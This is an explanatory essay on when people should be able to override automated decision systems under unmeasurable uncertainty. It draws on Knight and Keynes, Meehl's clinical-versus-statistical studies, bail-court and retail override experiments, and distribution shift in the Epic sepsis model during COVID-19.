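# When people should be able to override automated systems under unmeasurable uncertainty

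## Risk that can be measured and uncertainty that cannot

Human override means that a person replaces, changes or stops what an automated system recommends or does. How much of this power people should have depends partly on whether the dangers the system faces can be measured. *Frank Knight's century-old wisdom on risk, uncertainty, and profit* (2021) gives the example of an insurer that prices car theft cover using records of how many cars are stolen each year, by make, model and region. An insurer asked to cover damage from a technology that no one has yet put into service can still quote a price, but it has no record of past losses to base it on.

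In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances that they cannot. Economists now call the unmeasurable kind Knightian uncertainty.

### Knight and Keynes

Knight wanted to explain why some businesses earn a profit and others do not. He argued that a danger everyone can measure is only a cost. A champagne producer cannot predict which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the loss goes into the price along with wages and materials. Fire insurance lets people who own one building each treat fire as a regular cost too, by pooling enough buildings that the total loss becomes steady. Knight thought profit comes from the dangers that nobody can treat in this way.

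Knight sorted probability judgments by how people arrive at them. Anyone can work out that a perfect die lands on six one time in six, and throwing it a few hundred thousand times to check would be silly. It would be just as silly to calculate from first principles how many buildings in a region will burn, so insurers count fires. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can neither calculate nor count. The situation is so close to unique that there are too few similar cases to make a meaningful table. The manufacturer has an estimate and some feeling for how good it is. That feeling may be expressed as a fraction, say seven chances in ten, but Knight thought it badly misleading to read such a fraction as a probability in the insurer's sense.

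So the practical test is whether anyone can group the case with similar ones. Knight conceded that the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to how a person acts in one isolated case, because the person acts on a felt degree of confidence either way. But he added that few decisions in a life or a business really stand alone. The concession still matters for automation. A bank that uses a program to decide thousands of similar loans can compare the program's average with the record and tolerate its mistakes in single cases, but a hospital facing a disease that no doctor has seen before has no average to use.

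Later writers often reduce Knight's view to a distinction between the measurable and the unmeasurable. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, argue from Knight's published and unpublished writings that this misreads him. On their account, the word "unmeasurable" only marks the boundary between two classes. Knight's idea of true uncertainty combined a world in which some events really are undetermined, people's partial knowledge of that world, and the beliefs on which they act. If that reading is right, more data will reduce some uncertainty but never remove all of it.

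The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), but as a scale. He considered roulette not uncertain at all, life expectancy slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war was fully uncertain, as were the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote of these. People still have to act, and Keynes listed the habits that let them do so while appearing rational. One is to treat the present as a much better guide to the future than past experience warrants. An algorithm is any fixed or learned procedure that turns data into a prediction, recommendation or action, and it depends on a version of the same habit whenever it learns from past cases.

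### Ambiguity and large worlds

A person can know every possible outcome without knowing how likely each one is. Economists call this narrower kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and the standard example comes from the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox*, a university teaching page, describes the set-up. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. The player picks an urn, bets on a colour, and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out.

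Many people prefer the fifty-fifty urn to the undisclosed one whether they bet on red or black. Let *p* be the probability that such a person assigns to drawing red from the undisclosed urn. Preferring the fifty-fifty urn for red implies that *p* is below 0.5. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − *p* is below 0.5, which puts *p* above 0.5, so no value of *p* fits both choices. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer even rough probabilities from choices of this kind, although the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. His urns are evidence about how people choose, but a defender of probability theory can still call the pattern a mistake.

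The possible outcomes of a draw from the urns are also known, since the ball must be red or black. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose rules of rational choice Ellsberg was attacking, called a setting like this a small world. In a small world, the decision maker can list every possible state and every consequence of every action. Savage did not think his rules applied much beyond small worlds. His own counterexample was a picnic, since nobody can list in advance everything that might happen at one and plan for each possibility. Later writers call such settings large worlds, and they include full Knightian uncertainty, where some of the outcomes are unknown as well as the probabilities. Knight had allowed for this too, mentioning in passing events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

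Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, apply the contrast to decisions that people make with the help of AI. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm on the way. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool solved the small-world problem of which path is shorter, but the hiker was in a large world, where distance was only one of the things that mattered and the options included waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced.

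Authors define "Knightian uncertainty" differently. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term for cases in which people can identify the outcomes but not their probabilities, and "ignorance" for cases in which they cannot identify the outcomes either. Other authors use "Knightian uncertainty" for both kinds of case and call the first kind "ambiguity".

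### A matter of degree

Most real problems fall somewhere between the die and the picnic. *WARNING* (Lo and Mueller, 2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, divides this range into five levels and illustrates several with casinos.

| Level | What people can know | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Complete certainty | The exact outcome | The orbit of a planet under Newton's laws |
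| 2. Risk without uncertainty | Every possible outcome and its exact probability | An honest casino that posts its odds |
| 3. Fully reducible uncertainty | Every possible outcome, and the probabilities too after enough observation | An honest casino that does not post its odds |
| 4. Partially reducible uncertainty | Some regularities, with a remainder that no amount of data removes | A casino that may be dishonest and changes its rules without notice |
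| 5. Irreducible uncertainty | Nothing that data or reasoning can turn into a probability | A solar eclipse, for people 3,000 years ago |

The same paper illustrates the levels with a block that slides back and forth on a spring. Its position at time *t* is x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ), where A is the size of the swing, ω its speed and φ its starting point. At level 1 the observer knows that A = 2, ω = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, so the block's position at time 3.5 is exactly 1.7224. Level 2 adds random jitter from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 0.15, and the chance that the block lies outside the interval from 1.4284 to 2.0164 at that time is exactly 5 percent. At level 3 the observer does not know the size of the swing, its speed or the amount of jitter, but can estimate them from enough readings because they do not change. Lo and Mueller recover the speed of a noisy oscillator very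 accurately from 1,440 readings, one for each minute of a day.

At level 4, collecting more data is no longer enough, because the quantities may drift faster than anyone can estimate them, or the data may come from two different processes that alternate at random. Lo and Mueller see this level as the point at which finance and the other social sciences diverge from physics, because markets depend on human behaviour, which changes. They attribute nearly every failure of quantitative models in finance to a mismatch between the level of uncertainty and the method people used to handle it. "Nearly every" is a strong claim for a paper that argues from stylised examples, but it is clear how such a mismatch causes failures, since a method made for level 3 will keep producing precise but wrong estimates at level 4.

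Their eclipse example fits their definition of level 5 rather badly, because astronomers can now predict eclipses with certainty, so the old ignorance was never strictly irreducible. The example does show that a level describes what people know at a given date, and that the same event can move from one level to another as knowledge grows. A single problem can also contain several levels at once. Knight expected gradations, from nearly uniform groups of fire hazards to an almost unprecedented judgment, and he doubted that either pure extreme ever occurs. Sunstein calls the middle cases bounded uncertainty. For example, a regulator may know only that the probability of some harm lies between 10 and 20 percent. A band as narrow as 1.99 to 2 percent can practically be treated as risk, while one from 1 to 99 percent gives practically no information.

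### The Bayesian objection

Many economists have rejected the distinction altogether. For Bayesians, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything and revises as evidence comes in. We can infer the number from the bets a person would accept. If someone will pay at most $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain event happens, that person gives the event a probability of about 20 percent. Savage's theory extends the idea from bets to choices in general, and Milton Friedman relied on it when he dismissed Knight's distinction as invalid, in a passage that Sunstein quotes. On this view, people always have probabilities, even if they have not asked themselves what those probabilities are.

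The objection is strong when applied to override. An operator who leaves a machine running has made a choice, just as one who switches it off has, and that choice makes sense under some probabilities and not others, even if the operator refuses to state one.

Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities but denies that this answers Knight, who was concerned with objective ones. An observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labrador retrievers make about cars, strangers and odd noises, yet he argues that the dogs still face uncertainty. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could surely be brought to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. In a third example, an urn holds 250 blue and green balls in an undisclosed proportion, and a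 player wins $1,000 for drawing blue but loses $1,000 for drawing green. The player can pick a ball, but the pick does not reveal how many are blue. Sunstein thinks that treating the colours as equally likely does not help either, because the player has no more reason to assume that proportion than any other. He puts the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years in the same class, and asks on what basis a Bayesian would choose between 10 percent and 60 percent.

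Sunstein also concedes a good deal, since he thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually find either a frequency or a fairly narrow range. The narrower point that remains seems right. Anyone can produce a number, and there may be no evidence for it. An automated system can assign a figure such as 97 percent to a case unlike any in its data, and on the screen that figure looks the same as one based on a million similar cases.

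When a case has no precedent, the algorithm's past record no longer justifies trusting it, but the operator has no record with such cases either. The common claim that people handle them better than machines needs its own evidence, so the lack of precedent alone does not settle who should decide.

### Where the person stands

What an override involves depends on the person's role when the system acts. A loan officer may have to approve every decision a credit model proposes, so no loan goes out if the officer does nothing. A pilot supervises an autopilot, which flies the aircraft unless the pilot steps in. A fraud filter that blocks card payments at night may have nobody watching it, in which case a person can only correct its mistakes afterwards. Engineers often describe these three roles as having a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

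Approving each action can give the user less control than it appears to, even though it seems the strongest of the three positions. Benk and Sokol argue that when a tool offers a single output and the user can only accept or reject it, the AI has in effect made the choice. The hiker at the fork could have refused the left path, but that would not have raised the question of whether to walk on at all, which may be what matters in a large world.

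Automated systems in finance, medicine, transport, justice and business will eventually face dangers that have no recorded precedent. When should their operators be able to override them, and to what extent? Operators could be allowed to override a system at any time and to any extent, only within set limits of size, time, direction or procedure, or only by using a switch that brings it to a safe stop.

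## Why algorithms outperform people in stable conditions

The case for human override is weakest in stable environments, where the relations an algorithm learned from past cases continue to hold. Researchers have compared people with algorithms in such settings for about a century, and people have rarely done better, even against very crude algorithms. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence and previous record, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged who would succeed on parole. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse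 at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which a person and a formula predicted the same thing, such as a student's grades or a patient's recovery. In what Meehl called the clinical method, a person thought the facts over and reached a judgment. The statistical method combined the facts by a fixed rule. The studies compared ways of combining facts of any kind, so a formula could use a psychiatrist's impression as an input.

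In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman built a scale to predict how patients would respond. It had 30 items, some of them highly subjective psychiatric impressions, and she set the weights by judgment from earlier research. The hospital's psychiatrists made predictions too. Going by the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81 percent of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 percent. Hospital staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score. The psychiatrists' impressions were evidently useful, but much of their value was lost when the psychiatrists combined them in their heads.

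In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors had more information than an equation but did not predict students' first-year grades more accurately. The equation used two numbers, the student's high school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both numbers, other test results, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and they then interviewed each student themselves. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

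In every study that Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the person. He had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but a later correction of its statistics showed a tie.

### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

Grove and four colleagues later pooled the evidence in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, published in full in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s in which at least one person and one mechanical method had predicted something about health or human behaviour. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from diagnosis and parole violations to business failures and football games.

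Two of their rules for choosing studies make the result more convincing. They left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge hard cases while the formula had to predict all of them. They also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have only part of what the other had. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, and in most studies it had less.

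One meta-analysis took the median difference in accuracy for each study and counted a win only if the gap was reasonably large, such as 60 percent correct against 50 percent. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a second meta-analysis, from 2006, with a similar pattern. Of its 48 predictions, 52 percent favoured the statistical method, 38 percent were about equal and 10 percent favoured the clinician.

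Grove had hoped the eight exceptions would point to a field in which clinicians excel, but they had nothing obvious in common. He and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the extra information clinicians often had. Training and experience made little or no difference to how well people did against the formula.

Nearly half of the 136 studies were ties, so the evidence that people seldom do clearly better than formulas is stronger than the evidence that formulas usually do clearly better than people. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favor because it costs less. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That is a good reason for a hospital to prefer the formula, but two methods with the same overall accuracy may make mistakes about different patients. If they do, a person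 might still be able to correct some of the formula's errors.

### Why formulas win

Algorithms outperform people partly because they are consistent, whereas a clinician may give the same fact more weight on Monday than on Thursday. In a study published in 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to imitate each clinician's judgments as closely as possible. Every equation predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. It used the clinician's weights, flaws included, but applied them the same way every time. The improvement was small, but other researchers found the same pattern in 15 studies of various tasks. Later work suggested that even randomly chosen weights do about as well as weights copied from a clinician, in which case much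 of the advantage comes from consistency alone.

Formulas also start from the correct base rate, which is the share of similar cases in which the outcome occurs. A clinician who explains why a particular patient will recover has to guess at future events, such as the loss of a job. A formula is based on records of past cases, which already reflect the combined effect of such events. If unforeseen trouble usually upsets a fifth of promising cases, the formula will give those cases an 80 percent chance of success.

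A formula also draws on more cases than any person can remember, including the failures. Many professionals never learn how their predictions turned out, and telling them helps less than one might expect. In an earlier study by Goldberg (1965), judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they had been right, but they still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that weighted four test scores equally.

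All these advantages depend on past data still being a good guide to new cases. When a rule no longer fits, applying it consistently repeats the same errors.

### What an average hides

Recht argues that the formula outperforms people almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the comparison. The question must have only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Meehl thought clinical skill was indispensable for open-ended questions. The facts must also be machine-readable, which is much easier to achieve now than in 1954 because language models can process written medical records. Finally, each side's score is its average over many cases.

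The last condition does most of the work. Suppose that a group of prisoners have identical records. A rule that uses only the records must give all of them the same forecast, *p*. Let *q* be the share of the group who go on to reoffend. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The group's average score is

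q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast for every man is the group's rate of reoffending. Recht shows that under any other scoring rule, the best forecast still depends only on the rule and the group's rate. Nobody knows this rate in advance, but if future prisoners resemble past ones, the past rate is a good estimate, and a statistical formula provides it.

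An example shows what this leaves out. Suppose 100 men have identical records and 20 of them will reoffend. The formula gives each man a 20 percent chance. Officer A's estimates also average 20 percent, but they are inconsistent. Half the men get a 0 percent chance and the other half get 40 percent, regardless of who will reoffend. Officer B is just as inconsistent, except about one man, who has told her that he will commit a robbery as soon as he gets out. She gives him a 100 percent chance, and he does reoffend.

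| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected average score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 20% for every man | 0.160 |
| Officer A | 0% or 40%, at random | 0.200 |
| Officer B | 0% or 40% at random, but 100% for the man she knows about | 0.193 |

The formula has the best score, even though only officer B knew about the planned robbery. Her knowledge improved her average by about 0.007, but her inconsistency about the other 99 men worsened it by almost 0.04. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that she had nothing to contribute. Yet if she had accepted the formula's forecasts for the 99 and changed only the one for the man planning the robbery, her score would have been 0.154, the best of all.

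Some critics deny that averages apply to individuals at all. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 percent of a group of delinquents reoffend, it does not follow that any one of them has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because each will either reoffend or not. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with five live rounds and the other with one. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once will choose the second, even though there will be no series of trials to average. Their answer is convincing if the prisoner knows nothing else about the guns, but it does not apply to officer B, who knew something more about the man in front of her.

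Recht's derivation cannot explain the results of the 136 studies on its own. It proves that nobody can beat the group rates using the same data, but most of the clinicians had more data than the formula, and only experiments could show that the extra data seldom helped them. The derivation also assumes that the rates carry over to new cases. Recht writes that if new cases turn out completely differently from past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a good way to predict them.

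### The broken-leg case

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. In Grove and Meehl's version, an equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick to 84 percent. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg case" for any rare, decisive fact that a person can see and the formula leaves out. Each such fact may be too rare to be worth including in a formula, but there are many kinds, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

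Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to argue that people should not overrule the formula whenever they see a broken leg. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 patients and agree on 80, so they are equally accurate on those. On each of the other 20, exactly one of them is right. A clinician who was right about 12 of the 20 would be right about four more patients than the formula. Clinicians rarely beat formulas in the studies, so they cannot usually be right in most of the cases where they disagree with the formula.

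Meehl thought people see too many broken legs partly because they remember the cases in which they could have saved the formula from a mistake and overlook those in which they would have spoiled a correct prediction. They also treat weak evidence as though it were as strong as a hip cast. It is almost certain that the professor's leg is broken and that people in hip casts do not go to the cinema. A parole board that senses remorse in a prisoner cannot be sure that the remorse is real or that it will keep him from reoffending. Meehl's remedy was to keep a record of how often a clinician who insists that "this one is different" turns out to be right.

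Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this arithmetic. Many disagreements between a clinician and a formula may come from the clinician weighting ordinary facts inconsistently, rather than from special facts. A large number of these mistaken disagreements could hide a small number of correct ones. If so, discouraging clinicians from acting on broken legs without changing the rest of their judgment might make their predictions even worse. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinicians should accept the formula in general and depart from it only for clear-cut exceptions, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

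### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The best evidence on what happens when professionals can overrule a working algorithm comes from bail courts in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while limiting how many missed court or were arrested again. A simple points system gave them risk scores from 1 to 6 for each defendant, based on facts such as age, criminal record and current charges. The system recommended detaining about 16 percent of defendants. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

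A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct without being any worse at predicting it, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. This is hard to answer because the judge had jailed some of those people, and nobody can observe what they would have done if free.

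The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so that different judges saw similar people. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. They then fitted a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. They repeated the procedure for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate how much misconduct there would have been at each release rate if the algorithm had decided whom to release.

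On this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than a random choice of whom to release. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, which is higher than the rate would have been if everyone had been released. The 69 percent figure is less certain than the 90 percent figure, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6. The 90 percent figure also barely changes when each kind of misconduct is weighted by its harm to society. A more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm would have outperformed an estimated 95 percent of the judges.

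The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, had no more experience, and did not differ noticeably in sex, race or political party. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but no other background mattered.

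To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues used a method much like Goldberg's, building models that imitated each group's decisions using only the data available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, which suggests that good and bad judges used the recorded facts in the same way. But the weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them, as Goldberg's clinicians had, while the better judges did better than theirs. The better judges seem to have added useful private information, meaning relevant facts that the operator knows but the algorithm's data do not include.

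The weaker judges also had private information, but much of what they used was noise. They were less likely than the better judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

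This evidence about causes is weaker than the main result. Estimates for single judges were so noisy that the researchers counted a judge as high-skill whenever the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. The high-skill group may therefore include some judges who were probably worse than the algorithm. The noise also means that a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm could not reliably identify them. The judges also had little chance to discover a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the algorithm doesn't take into account. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

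### Overrides in business

Companies can test overrides more directly by allowing them for some decisions and not others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) did this in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, at a retailer of car replacement parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool that made decisions about its products. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

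The average again combined losses and gains. The merchants lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. This is likely because the tool has plenty to learn from when a part has a long sales history, but not when the part is newer, and a merchant may know things about the market that don't yet show up in the sales figures. If so, the merchants were most useful where the tool had the least data. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the conditions in which people might need to take over, although a fairly new car part is still much like older ones.

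The stage at which people intervene may also matter. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Profits rose by 4.92 percent on average compared with full automation. Merchants contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the machine, which is roughly the division of labour that Meehl's studies would support. The two experiments tested different decisions, however, so the gap between the earlier loss of 5.77 percent and this gain does not measure the benefit of moving the override from output to input.

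The experiment also showed that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. An error that leaves a shop with a few spare brake pads may cost much less than an equally large error that leaves it with none. Studies that measure only accuracy, including most in Meehl's tradition, may therefore overstate or understate the value of an override.

People also tend to err in one direction when they adjust forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments to supply-chain forecasts were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that the forecasters were too optimistic about sales.

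At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, algorithms price most of the products, while managers oversee the algorithms and can overrule their prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how the managers' interventions affected the company's results. They found that some interventions helped and others did harm, and that simple rules could partly predict which ones would help. A company in that position can therefore allow some overrides and block others.

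*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together improved on both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations showed losses on tasks that involved making a decision and did considerably better on creative tasks such as writing. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so nearly all of them tested much weaker systems than those now in use. With stronger AI, a person's involvement would presumably lower performance on more tasks, unless people also get better at recognising when to defer.

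### Cases unlike the earlier ones

In almost all of these studies, the new cases came from much the same population as the old ones. The bail algorithm was built on data about the city's own defendants, and officials had updated it several times to reflect changes among them. The evidence therefore supports a strong presumption against overriding an algorithm that is working in the conditions it was built for. This fits the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's principle that complex algorithms do best in stable worlds. The evidence gives much less guidance about unprecedented dangers.

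In response to the objection that formulas go out of date as the world changes, Grove and Meehl pointed out that clinicians also learned from the past, so a change that makes a formula less accurate may make their judgments less accurate too. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that people will adapt, but it does not show that people and formulas lose the same amount of accuracy or recover equally fast. Grove and Meehl accepted that researchers would have to retest and update a formula after a major social change, such as a new probation law. They thought a few hundred cases would be enough to check a formula's accuracy in a clinic.

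The bail study's data end on 16 March 2020, when the city temporarily stopped using the algorithm because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can tell from the earlier cases whether the judges or the algorithm would have performed better under the changed conditions that followed.

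## How an algorithm fails when conditions change, and whether it can tell

The pandemic that cut short the bail study also changed conditions for many other algorithms. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the algorithm is used on cases that differ from those it was built on. The algorithm rarely breaks down visibly, because it keeps applying its old weights to the new cases.

### Kinds of shift

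A model fitted to past cases links certain inputs to an outcome. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (Parmigiani, 2023) gives the usual names for what can change. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. In a concept shift, the outcome becomes more or less likely for the same inputs. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common overall. Real changes often combine several of these.

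When inputs move outside the range a model has seen, the model extends the pattern it fitted, whether or not that pattern holds there. Even a change in how data are recorded can cause this. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives medical examples, and its supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. The model's accuracy dropped suddenly when the data software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

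The link between input and outcome can change while the inputs look the same. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were rarely positive unless the patient was having a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in many other conditions, so a model trained on results from the old tests will overestimate the chance of a heart attack when a new test is positive.

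An algorithm can also fail when a new kind of outcome appears. If a patient has a disease that isn't on a diagnostic model's fixed list, the model has to choose one that is. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States, relied too heavily on seasonal patterns and completely missed the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, which came at an unusual time of year.

People may also change their behaviour because of the model. If borrowers learn that a credit model favours applicants with several bank accounts, they can open more accounts without becoming more likely to repay.

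For an example of such a failure, suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with a fever, 40 of whom had bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alarm fitted to these records estimates a 40 percent chance of bacterial sepsis for every patient with a fever, and it alerts a nurse whenever its estimate is above 30 percent. Then a new virus brings in 200 more patients with a fever, none of whom has bacterial sepsis.

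| | Before the virus | After the virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a fever | 100 | 300 |
| Patients with bacterial sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of sepsis that the alarm reports | 40% | 40% |
| Actual share with sepsis | 40% | 13% |
| False alerts | 60 | 260 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The alarm now overstates the danger threefold, and false alerts have more than quadrupled. Yet its average score has improved, because the new patients all have the same outcome and the alarm's forecast for them, though wrong, is on the correct side of 50 percent. The part of the score that a better forecast could remove, (*p* − *q*)², has risen from zero to 0.07. A hospital that tracked only the average score would conclude that the alarm had improved.

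### The sepsis model at Michigan

Something similar seems to have happened in the spring of 2020 at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system built into its record software. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the original version was a form of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. It used facts such as a patient's demographic details, laboratory results, scans and medication.

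Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting that there were too many sepsis alerts, and in April the hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of bacterial infection, but during the pandemic many patients had fevers caused by a virus.

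Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 percent to 21 percent. Alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day.

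Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Another explanation they offer for the higher share is that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. As a rough check, if the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off alerts, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14 percent. The rise from 14 to 21 percent must come from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker. Some of those alerts may have been justified, since more than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But the hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate warning could have prompted the wrong treatment.

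In a test on admitted patients before the pandemic, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before a patient's tests or treatment. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. A new disease changes both patients' symptoms and how doctors respond to them, so it changes the data that such a model relies on.

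Nurses noticed the problem at Michigan because it produced so many alerts. The total across the 24 hospitals would not have revealed it, because in the first week after the first COVID-19 case that total was 911 alerts a day, almost the same as the week before. If the virus had instead suppressed alerts for patients who did have sepsis, the problem would have been even harder for staff to notice.

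### Why financial crises defeat learning

A hospital facing a new virus can collect hundreds of cases within weeks. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that an algorithm has much less to learn from when the task is preventing or resolving a financial crisis. But they expect AI to do well at routine supervision, such as detecting fraud, where data are plentiful, the rules rarely change and mistakes do little harm.

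A typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic crisis in only one year in 43. Pooling many countries gives more crises to study, but they happened under different laws and institutions.

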